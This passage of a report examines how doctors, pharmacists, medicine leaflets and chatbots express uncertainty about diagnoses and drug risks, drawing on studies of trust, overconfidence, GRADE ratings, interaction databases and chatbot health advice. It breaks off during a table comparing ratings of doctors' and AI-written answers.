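Complexity means that too many factors interact for a doctor to see clearly what is going on. For example, a woman might have high blood pressure, take a blood thinner and be getting over flu. Any of these could matter, and few studies will have included patients with all three.

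The distinction is useful because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response. A further test, such as a lumbar puncture, could settle whether she has had a bleed, but no test can predict whether she will have a migraine next year. If the doctor only says "I'm not sure", she can't tell which kind of uncertainty the doctor means.

Doctors sometimes make the source of their uncertainty clear. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* classifies the expressions of uncertainty that clinicians used with patients at memory clinics. About half concerned probability. One clinician told a patient with mild impairment that the risk of developing dementia in the next three to four years was about 50%. Another expressed ambiguity, telling a patient that there was "too little information yet" to determine what was going on.

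The categories overlap more than the taxonomy suggests. *Navigating the uncertainty* describes a criticism by Pomare and colleagues, who checked the taxonomy against 94 articles. They argued that uncertainties don't occur in isolation, and they added two sources of uncertainty, health systems and ethics. The headache case supports their point about overlap, because the blood thinner makes a bleed more likely and also makes figures from other patients a poorer guide.

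### What the rules ask for

The General Medical Council regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Its guidance *Decision making and consent*, in force since November 2020, requires doctors to give patients the information they want or need to make a decision. This usually includes any uncertainty about the diagnosis or the outlook, and the options for investigating further. It also includes the benefits, possible harms and chance of success of each treatment and of doing nothing.

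Doctors must be clear about the limits of their knowledge and, when they can't answer a question, tell the patient whether they themselves don't know or the matter is "inherently uncertain". In the headache case, the doctor might not know how reliable the scan is nine hours after the pain began, but a specialist would, so the patient could ask for a specialist's opinion. Nobody knows whether she will have another attack next year, so asking a specialist about that wouldn't help.

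Under GMC guidance, doctors may only withhold information a patient needs if sharing it would cause serious harm. Serious harm means more than that the patient might become upset or refuse treatment.

The guidance also recommends that doctors discuss in advance how they will monitor a treatment's effect and review the decision, because some things become clearer once treatment starts. Doctors have a similar practice for uncertain diagnoses, called safety-netting. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) describes it as advice that helps patients identify when to seek further help.

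Good safety-netting covers what to expect, what would change the assessment, and when to return. The doctor might tell the woman that a migraine should ease within three days. She should come back at once if she notices drowsiness, a stiff neck or another sudden, severe pain, because these would suggest something else. This advice gives her a way to find out if the diagnosis is wrong without having to judge how likely that is. A chatbot that says only "I'm not sure" doesn't tell its user what to watch for or when to seek help.

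### GRADE's four levels of certainty

Medicine has a more formal system for research evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The World Health Organization uses it, as does Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. Reviewers gather the studies on a question and rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

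Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start with a rating of high. Observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens to people who did or didn't get the treatment, usually start at low. Reviewers then look for reasons to change the rating. The examples in the table use an invented drug for preventing severe migraine attacks.

| Reason | Rating | Example |
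|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lower | The results leave out people who stopped taking the drug |
| Inconsistency | Lower | Some trials found a large benefit and others found none |
| Indirectness | Lower | The trials enrolled only people under 40 |
| Imprecision | Lower | There were so few participants that the drug might have a large benefit or none |
| Publication bias | Lower | Trials with disappointing results probably never appeared in print |
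| Large effect | Higher | People on the drug had fewer than half as many attacks |
| Dose and response | Higher | Larger doses prevented more attacks |
| Bias in the other direction | Higher | The drug did well although sicker people were taking it |

A serious problem usually lowers the evidence rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Suppose trials found that 20 in 100 people on a drug had a severe attack within a year, compared with 30 in 100 on a dummy pill. If the trials were small and enrolled only people under 40, the rating for a woman of 60 would fall from high to low. The reasons for raising a rating mostly apply to observational studies.

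Each level also has standard wording, so that a reader can tell from the sentence how good the evidence is.

| Certainty | What the rating means | The finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The drug reduces severe attacks |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | The drug probably reduces severe attacks |
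| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The drug may reduce severe attacks |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on severe attacks |

The estimate is the same in every row, 20 in 100 against 30 in 100. Only the strength of the evidence changes, and the wording changes with it. So "probably" has a stated basis in a GRADE statement, which it lacks in most conversation and most chatbot answers.

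A patient can still misread GRADE's wording. "The drug may reduce severe attacks" describes how certain the evidence is, but it sounds like a statement about her own chances. Her own outcome is uncertain even when the evidence is excellent. On these figures, 70 in 100 people would have had no attack even without the drug and 20 have one despite it, so only about 10 benefit. A doctor has to convey both the certainty of the evidence and the patient's odds, but GRADE's wording covers only the certainty.

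The ratings are also judgements, so two panels can reach different ratings from the same trials. GRADE attaches no fixed probability to "probably" or "may", so nobody can check its calibration as directly as a weather forecaster's. The doctor also can't use the ratings to determine whether the woman in the emergency department has had a bleed.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Doctors often fear that admitting uncertainty will damage a patient's confidence in them. In 2002, Ogden and colleagues gave matched questionnaires to 66 general practitioners and 550 patients in south-east England, in one of the 19 studies that Dahm and colleagues reviewed. Most people in both groups thought that spoken phrases such as "Let's see what happens" would damage a patient's confidence the most, and patients rated them as more damaging than the doctors expected. Both groups thought it was harmless or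 even helpful for a doctor to look something up in a book or on a computer, but they thought that asking a nurse for advice would do harm.

This survey asked people what they believed would affect them, so it can't show what happens in a consultation. "Let's see what happens" did badly, even though it admits ignorance less plainly than "I don't know". It asks the patient to wait without explaining what for. Looking something up at least shows that the doctor is doing something about what they don't know.

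Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 71 parents. Each parent read about a doctor who conveyed uncertainty about a child's diagnosis in one of three ways: saying they were "not sure", listing several diseases that could be the cause, or naming the most likely ones. Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. Parents responded about equally well to the other two versions.

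The experiment was small, with about 24 parents in each group. The better-received versions also gave parents more information by naming possible diseases. The reported outcomes don't include whether parents understood how unsure the doctor was, so the gentler wording may have preserved trust partly because parents didn't notice the uncertainty.

Patients can also mistake the word "possible" for a tactful way of breaking bad news. Pighin and Bonnefon (2011) describe a finding that people who interpreted the word this way also thought the bad outcome very likely. A doctor who uses "possible" literally may therefore leave a patient expecting that outcome.

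Plainly admitting uncertainty looks less harmful in studies closer to real practice. In a study of 100 American doctors by Epstein and colleagues, which Dahm and colleagues also reviewed, doctors who said things like "I don't know" to actors posing as patients were not rated lower in a survey of 4,746 patients. Another study in that review, by Cousin and colleagues, found lower satisfaction only when male patients dealt with a female doctor who expressed uncertainty. Those patients may have been reacting to the doctor's gender as much as to her words.

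*Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* reports that patients were more satisfied when doctors expressed more uncertainty. But those doctors also gave more information and did more to involve the patient, and the association did not hold independently of other factors. The safest conclusion is probably that saying "I don't know" does less harm when the doctor also offers something useful.

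Cox and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025. They showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one video the doctor openly discussed what was uncertain, and in the other the doctor did not mention it.

About 64% of participants preferred the doctor who discussed the uncertainty, even though that video worried people more, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust rose by 0.17 points, which could be chance. The 99% confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 0.65, so a large loss of trust is unlikely, at least among people like the participants, two thirds of whom were over 50 and three quarters of whom had degrees.

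The most common reason participants gave for their preference was wanting to be better informed, so they may have liked the extra detail more than the doubt itself. A minority found the doubt unnecessary or frightening. One was nervous because the doctor called cancer unlikely but didn't rule it out, and no honest wording could have satisfied that person. Neither education nor a questionnaire about tolerance of uncertainty predicted which video people would prefer, so doctors can't easily guess a patient's preference in advance.

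Open discussion also didn't clearly make people more likely to return to hospital if their symptoms got worse. After either video, most said they would return, which left little room for improvement, and people who say they will return don't always do so.

### Ranges and vague statements

Expressing doubt in numbers seems to reduce trust less than expressing it in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on statistics rather than diagnoses. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The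 table gives the average ratings.

| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without clearly reducing their trust in it or in its source. Across the four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range. The statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly lowered it.

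In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Giving the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made it seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people. Trust in the number may have fallen slightly, but trust in its source did not change.

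The verbal statement and the numerical range differ in precision as well as format. Readers can learn from either that the figure could be wrong, but "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't specify by how much. A verbal statement as precise as the range, such as "it could be out by about one part in twenty", might have done as well. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that precision stops people from taking the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

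It is also reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. When van der Bles and colleagues added the word "estimated" to a figure, people trusted it just as much but didn't see it as any less certain. Unchanged trust is therefore a poor goal, because a doctor or a chatbot could achieve it with hedges so mild that nobody notices them.

Ranges have a similar weakness. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people saw the number as about equally uncertain. They noticed that there was doubt but not how much, perhaps because they had no way of knowing whether 71,000 either way was a lot. A doctor could supply that context.

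Some patients also find ranges hard to use. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much mammography reduces breast cancer deaths. The confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted to see it.

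### What patients actually hear

Estimates of how often doctors express uncertainty depend heavily on how researchers count. In *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of clinic visits. Tai-Seale, Stults and colleagues (2012) instead divided 385 videotaped visits by older patients into topics. Patients expressed uncertainty in 20% of the topics, and doctors in slightly more than half as many.

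These results may not conflict. If a doctor had an independent 11% chance of voicing doubt on each topic, about 69% of ten-topic visits would include at least one expression of doubt. The per-visit figure makes doctors look open, but a patient could still hear nothing about the uncertainty that mattered.

When patients are most worried, doctors seem to rarely say outright that they don't know. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* reports that when actors posing as patients told doctors they feared "something serious", "I don't know" was the least common response. It also describes patients with late cancer diagnoses whose doctors had often given them a harmless explanation at first, without discussing alternatives. Researchers chose these patients because their diagnoses were late, so their experiences may not be typical.

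Doctors also differ widely in what they tell patients about the same case. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, asked 36 hospital doctors what they would tell a typical patient in four written scenarios. The doctors varied in which alternative diagnoses they discussed and how far they acknowledged that tests or diagnoses could be wrong. They hinted at doubt more often than they stated it explicitly. Some withheld their doubts to avoid worrying patients, while others shared them for the same reason.

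Safety-netting was common in all four scenarios, but according to THIS Institute's summary of the study, doctors often did it without mentioning that the diagnosis might be wrong. The woman with the headache might be told to come back if it gets worse, but not the main reason, which is that a normal scan can miss a bleed.

### Doctors are often too sure themselves

A doctor who is wrongly certain can follow the GMC's guidance perfectly and still mislead a patient, because the guidance covers only uncertainty that the doctor is aware of.

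In a 2013 experiment, researchers gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the test results, and at each stage they gave their diagnoses and stated how confident they were.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

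The doctors' accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but their confidence was less than one point lower out of ten. If a confidence rating of 7.2 means 72%, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could make an error harder to discover.

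The size of the gap depends on the choice of cases, as it did in the experiments with chatbot answers. Few doctors mostly see cases that 94% of their colleagues would get wrong. The doctors' confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the case, which is more worrying because a patient would then get little warning from how sure the doctor sounded.

Other research suggests this was not an isolated result. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed how well clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The two often didn't match. Some studies found overconfidence, especially on complex cases, and others found underconfidence, including among trainees. Experience didn't reliably improve the match, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising a complex case. Most of the 77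 studies used written cases, and the review did not assess their quality.

Extra information made clinicians more confident even when it had no diagnostic value, much as longer explanations made readers more confident in a chatbot's answers. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that differences in trainee doctors' average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in their accuracy. The trainees wanted to consult another source in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

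Aiyer and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians became better calibrated when they had feedback during training or had to consider alternative diagnoses explicitly. Simply asking them to reflect did not seem to work. In one study, a panel from several specialties was better calibrated than a single clinician. But according to *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties*, an editorial from January 2026, medical schools seldom teach how to approach uncertainty, and doctors mostly learn it from experience and trusted colleagues.

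Doctors can't reliably learn from experience when they don't find out what happened to their patients. If the woman with the headache gets worse and goes to a different hospital, the first doctor may never hear of it. Aiyer and colleagues warn that clinicians without clear feedback may carry on as if they had been right, and become more confident as a result.

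## How do pharmacists and medicine leaflets express uncertainty about drugs?

Doctors mostly learn to handle uncertainty from experience, but pharmacists have a standard routine for answering questions about drugs. *The Medical Information Scientific Process* describes a five-step routine by Watanabe and colleagues, which Kirkwood expanded to seven steps. In Kirkwood's version, the pharmacist finds out who is asking, gathers background, works out the real question, searches, weighs the evidence, answers and follows up.

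### Finding the real question

The University of Connecticut School of Pharmacy (2023) teaches working pharmacists a similar routine. The pharmacists first restate the question and ask why the person wants to know, because the reason can change the answer. For example, someone who asks whether a drug causes drowsiness may be thinking of taking it, or may have just nodded off at the wheel and need an answer at once.

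The pharmacist then looks for missing facts about the patient. The course recommends asking when patients last took a medicine, because it is easy to answer "do you take it regularly?" with a vague yes. Pharmacy records are also more reliable than a patient's memory of their other medicines. The facts that matter depend on the question. If a mother asks about taking a drug while breastfeeding, the pharmacist needs to know the baby's age and whether it was premature.

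Pharmacists usually start their search with reference works and drug databases. These are often enough for a question about a dose or a known side effect, but they can be out of date. To compare two drugs or judge an unusual use, pharmacists go on to the original studies and check whether the studies were large enough, whether the effect was big enough to matter, and whether the participants resembled the patient. Pharmacists normally consult two or three sources.

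One of the course's practice cases shows how a pharmacist who checks only a list of risky drugs could give a confident but misleading answer. An 80-year-old woman has fallen and broken her wrist after taking more of the sedative lorazepam than usual, and a doctor asks whether trazodone would be a safer treatment for her insomnia. The Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that may be unsuitable for older people, doesn't flag trazodone, but that reflects a lack of studies showing harm, not evidence that the drug is safe. A study of 15,582 nursing home residents found low-dose trazodone no safer than lorazepam's class of drugs when it came to injuries from falls.

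Pharmacists who don't have the full answer should give the part they know and say when they will provide the rest. If they can't find it, they can ask a specialist. Afterwards they record the answer and check whether the person followed the advice and whether it worked. This gives them some of the feedback that doctors and chatbot users often lack.

### Can someone on sertraline take ibuprofen?

Suppose a customer who takes sertraline, an antidepressant of the SSRI type, asks to buy ibuprofen, a painkiller of the NSAID type. SSRIs reduce how much serotonin is taken up by platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. This makes platelets less able to clump together, according to *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRI)*, a training page from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. Ibuprofen also interferes with platelets and can damage the stomach lining, so the main worry is stomach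 bleeding.

Information for patients gives little idea of how risky it is to take ibuprofen with sertraline. The NHS lists ibuprofen among medicines that "may not mix well" with sertraline. The leaflet reproduced in emc's *Sertraline 50mg, 100mg film-coated Tablets* includes it in a list of 23 kinds of medicine to discuss with a doctor. The list also includes omeprazole, which doctors often prescribe to protect the stomach from painkillers like ibuprofen.

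*Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors increase risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding* (Alam, Qasswal and colleagues, 2022) combined ten observational studies of people taking NSAIDs. The odds of a bleed were 75% higher in those who also took an SSRI, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 133%. The known mechanism makes a real increase plausible, but its size is uncertain because results varied widely between studies and the researchers couldn't adjust for stomach-protecting drugs. An earlier review gave odds 4.25 times as high for people taking both drugs, but it probably compared them with people taking neither, so its figure would include the risk from the NSAID itself.

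What a 75% increase in the odds means for a customer depends on their risk without sertraline. If that risk is *p*, adding sertraline raises it to

$$p' = \frac{1.75\,p}{1 + 0.75\,p}$$

Suppose 5 in 1,000 healthy people who take ibuprofen regularly would have a bleed within a year. If they also took sertraline, about 9 in 1,000 would. In a group where 40 in 1,000 would have a bleed without sertraline, adding it would raise the figure to about 68. The same relative increase means four extra bleeds per 1,000 people in the first group and 28 in the second.

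The pharmacist therefore needs to ask about anything that raises the customer's own risk. The MHRA lists old age, past ulcers, heavy drinking and other drugs that affect bleeding, such as warfarin. In *Risk of hospitalization from drug-drug interactions in the Elderly*, people on SSRIs had about three times the risk of bleeding if they also took an NSAID, but this difference could have been due to chance. Among those who had bled before, the risk was 5.6 times as high, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

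Dose and duration matter too. Alam and colleagues counted only people who had taken both drugs for at least a week, so their result doesn't apply directly to one tablet for a headache. In Med Ed 101's *SSRI and NSAID Interaction; Is It Relevant?*, a clinical pharmacist admits that "you don't really know how seriously to take it". The pharmacist first asks whether the patient needs both drugs, then looks at how much of each they take and how often.

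The simplest answer for this customer may be to buy paracetamol instead, which is usually safer with sertraline, according to Patient.info's *Can I take Sertraline and Ibuprofen together?*. But bpac, which advises prescribers in New Zealand, points out that combining sertraline with ibuprofen isn't forbidden. A pharmacist might reasonably accept the risk for a healthy adult who needs a few tablets and can't take paracetamol. Someone who has had an ulcer, takes warfarin or needs ibuprofen every day should go back to the prescriber, who can change one of the drugs or add one to protect the stomach. Anyone who takes both drugs should know the signs of a bleed, such as black, tarry stools or vomit that looks like coffee grounds, and get help immediately if they appear.

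The customer's question may also leave out a more serious danger. In a toolkit, Healthcare Improvement Scotland (2019) asks pharmacists to check whether patients on NSAIDs need them, are at high risk, and take the "triple whammy" of an NSAID, a diuretic and a certain type of blood pressure drug, a combination that can damage the kidneys. A customer who asks only about sertraline wouldn't learn of that risk unless the pharmacist asked about other medicines.

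### Severity and evidence

Drug interaction databases often rate an interaction's severity separately from the quality of the evidence for it. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) gives the categories for the British National Formulary (BNF) and Micromedex, an American database. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* gives those for Lexicomp, which is also American.

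| Database | How serious it would be | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| BNF | Severe, moderate, mild, unknown | Study, anecdotal, theoretical |
| Micromedex | Contraindicated, major, moderate, minor | Established, theoretical, probable |
| Lexicomp | Major, moderate, minor | Excellent, good, fair, poor |

Lexicomp also has a third scale for what to do, from A (no known interaction) to X (avoid the combination).

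With a single rating, readers could easily mistake a severe warning for a well-proven one. In the 2018 Micromedex data, 72% of interactions were in the top two categories for severity, but controlled studies had clearly established only 9% of all interactions. Even if that 9% were all severe, they would be only about one in eight of those in the top two categories. The other warnings may still be right, since researchers can hardly test in a trial whether a combination kills people.

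The evidence labels can still mislead someone who uses more than one database. In the BNF, "theoretical" means that experts predict an interaction from how the drugs work. In Micromedex, it means that the documentation strongly suggests an interaction but well-controlled studies are missing. Micromedex calls its weakest evidence "probable".

The databases also differ in which drug pairs they list as interacting. Kontsioti and colleagues compared these two with the official French list and found 121,351 interacting pairs, of which 78% appeared in only one source and fewer than 6% in all three. This is partly because the sources cover different drugs, but even among drugs found in all three, only 16% of the pairs were listed by all of them. The French list gave the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol its lowest severity rating, while the BNF rated it severe.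 The French regulator later raised its rating.

The BNF gives neither rating for ibuprofen with sertraline. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS) explains that the BNF omits both when two drugs simply have the same kind of effect on the body, such as making bleeding more likely. SPS suggests starting with the BNF, then checking the manufacturers' product information and *Stockley's Drug Interactions*, a reference work that describes the evidence for each interaction in detail.

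### How people read "common" and "rare"

Medicine leaflets in Europe describe side effects using a scale of words set out by the European Commission in 1998. The examples come from the sertraline leaflet.

| Word | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | Headache |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Constipation |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Stomach bleeding |
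| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Double vision |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | None listed |
| Not known | The data don't allow an estimate | Partial loss of vision |

In a medicine leaflet, "not known" means that the frequency of a side effect can't be estimated, not that the effect is even rarer than "very rare". Four of the six "not known" effects in the sertraline leaflet were discovered after the drug went on sale. Reports from patients and doctors can show that an effect happens, but not how many people took the drug without getting it.

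*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten British experiments on this scale, all led by Dianne Berry or Peter Knapp. Participants read a short leaflet that gave the frequency of side effects in words or in numbers, then estimated the chance of getting them. Words led to higher estimates than numbers, by an average of 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare".

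*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 120 patients taking statins to lower their cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put the chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. A rare effect happens to at most 0.1% of people, so the average estimate from patients who read the word was at least 180 times too high.

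Even readers given the number gave an average estimate at least 20 times too high, though a few wild guesses could explain that. If 4% of readers said 50% and everyone else was right, the average would be about 2%. For the average to reach 18% in the same way, more than a third of readers would have to say 50%, so misreading the word must be much more common.

People who saw numbers were more satisfied with the information and said they would be more likely to take the drug. But nearly all the experiments used imaginary situations, and participants answered right after reading. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of official rules and formats for medicine information, and none directly showed a reduction in medication errors or harm from drugs.

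Adding a number to the word doesn't solve the problem. In a trial with 339 people, those who saw both gave higher estimates for every side effect of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, though only four of the differences were statistically significant. The sertraline leaflet uses this combined format, as in "Common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". The wording leaves out the lower end of the range, so readers can't tell that a common effect may happen to only 1 in 100. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations* surveyed 1,003 adults in England and found that 45% of those shown the combined format thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them.

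The official scale's odd definitions may not be the only cause. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, people saw a frequency and chose the word for it. For 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official "uncommon". If people consistently used "common" for such low frequencies, they shouldn't read it as 34%. Perhaps a small chance of harm seems large to people whether they see it as a number or a word. People don't interpret other words much better. Patients in one general practice study took "rarely" to mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%. A chatbot that accurately repeats a leaflet's wording can therefore still leave its user badly misinformed about the risk.

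Numbers can mislead too if they give only the relative increase in risk. In 1995, press reports and letters sent to British doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies. The risk had doubled, but the absolute increase was only about 1 in 7,000.

Wording may affect how people feel after taking a tablet. In one trial, everyone took a placebo, a tablet with no active ingredient. Of those who read the standard description of its side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive description.

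### Why the FDA dropped its pregnancy letters

For decades, prescription drug labels in the United States gave each drug a letter, A, B, C, D or X, for its use in pregnancy. A drug could get a C because it had harmed animal fetuses or because nobody had done the studies. D and X drugs could carry similar risks, because a drug got an X when its risk clearly outweighed any benefit to the pregnant woman. People easily misread the letters as a scale of increasing danger.

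In December 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule replacing the letter categories for drug risk in pregnancy with written summaries. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (2014) describes the letters as confusing and too simple to convey the risks. In a statement carried by Drug Store News, Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, said the system "was misinterpreted as a grading system". The new summaries explain what is known about the benefits and risks for the mother and the baby.

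The FDA had also proposed standard sentences about risk in 2008, but dropped them because they "had the same limitations as the letter categories". Standard wording can work better when it expresses only one thing, as GRADE's does for the certainty of evidence. The pregnancy letters combined how much harm a drug might do, how much anyone knew about it, and whether its benefits justified the risk. The interaction databases avoid some of this confusion by rating severity and evidence separately.

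A written summary takes longer to read than a letter and makes drugs harder to compare quickly. Manufacturers write it for health professionals, and the FDA advises patients to talk to one. The change also doesn't apply to medicines sold without a prescription, so packets of over-the-counter ibuprofen in the United States don't include the new summaries.

### Advice and alerts in practice

Studies of medicines information centres, where pharmacists and other specialists research questions, give some idea of how often they find gaps in the evidence. *Questions about complementary and alternative medicine* examined 100 answers from Norwegian centres about herbal and other alternative remedies, which often have little research behind them. Information was lacking in 32% of the answers about particular patients and 44% of those about interactions.

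A pharmacist who finds a gap in the evidence may not mention it to the person who asked. *Assessment of the Use and Status of New Drug Information Centers* found that centres in Ethiopian public hospitals collected most of the background they needed, and all but one used several sources. But only one centre gave reasons when the literature was inadequate. These results don't show how often pharmacists at a shop counter ask questions or admit doubt, and a queue of customers would leave them less time for either.

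Software can check for drug interactions automatically, but doctors and pharmacists override most of its alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which they overrode a median of 87% of interaction alerts (range 49% to 96%). *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes this to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent databases.

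Overriding an alert is often the right decision. At one large hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. Only about four in 48 mattered, so staff who overrode 87% could have heeded every important one, but they are likely to miss some because the important alerts look much like the rest. The hospital later cut alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If it kept all the important ones, about a third of those 12 would matter.

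Alerts have more effect when they are harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes one hospital's software, which had three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0% (517 of more than 52,000). The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the strength of the alert may not explain the whole difference. A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is at least as easy to ignore as these reminders.

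Alerts may also work better when they are specific to the patient. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, alerts appeared for patients whose genes made them slower to break down certain NSAIDs. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, including 70% of those for the slowest group. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken an NSAID before, perhaps because they thought a patient who had tolerated one before would do so again.

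## How do chatbots compare with doctors and pharmacists on health questions?

Many people now ask chatbots about their health before or instead of seeing a professional. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% found it somewhat helpful.

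People can find an answer helpful without being sure it is right. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports an earlier survey of 5,111 adults, from October 2025. Only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Of those who got information from health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate. Among frequent chatbot users, 45% called the information from chatbots highly accurate, perhaps because use builds trust, or because people who trust chatbots use them more. Users who doubt a chatbot's accuracy may still follow its advice, as people in the weight-guessing experiment followed an adviser they couldn't check.

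### When people describe the symptoms themselves

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten conditions, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers first gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then randomly assigned almost 1,300 people to discuss a scenario with one of these models or to use another method, usually a search engine.

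| Who assessed the scenario | Named the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | Over 56% |
| Person using a model | Under 35% | About 44% |
| Person using a search engine | Over 40% | – |

Given a complete description, the models could name the condition 95% of the time, but most people using them could not. That figure overstates how good the models were at giving advice, because even without users they often chose the wrong action, such as seeing a family doctor when the case needed a hospital. Overall, people with a chatbot made no better decisions than people without one, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

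Participants often didn't know which facts a model needed. The models' replies also mixed good and bad suggestions, which people had trouble telling apart, and some people ignored a correct diagnosis. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. Two participants describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

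A chatbot's confidence can at best be calibrated to the description it receives. If most people who type a certain description have a harmless condition, that diagnosis will usually be right, but it may still be wrong for someone who left out a crucial fact.

The participants were acting out written cases, so they had no symptoms of their own to check. Real patients do, but they may be frightened or in too much pain to type much. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions.

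### When people read a finished answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge a finished answer without a conversation. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, classing 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. "Low accuracy" is a broad label, since it could apply to an answer if three of the four physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate.

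In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or an AI. They were right about half the time, which is about what chance would give. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
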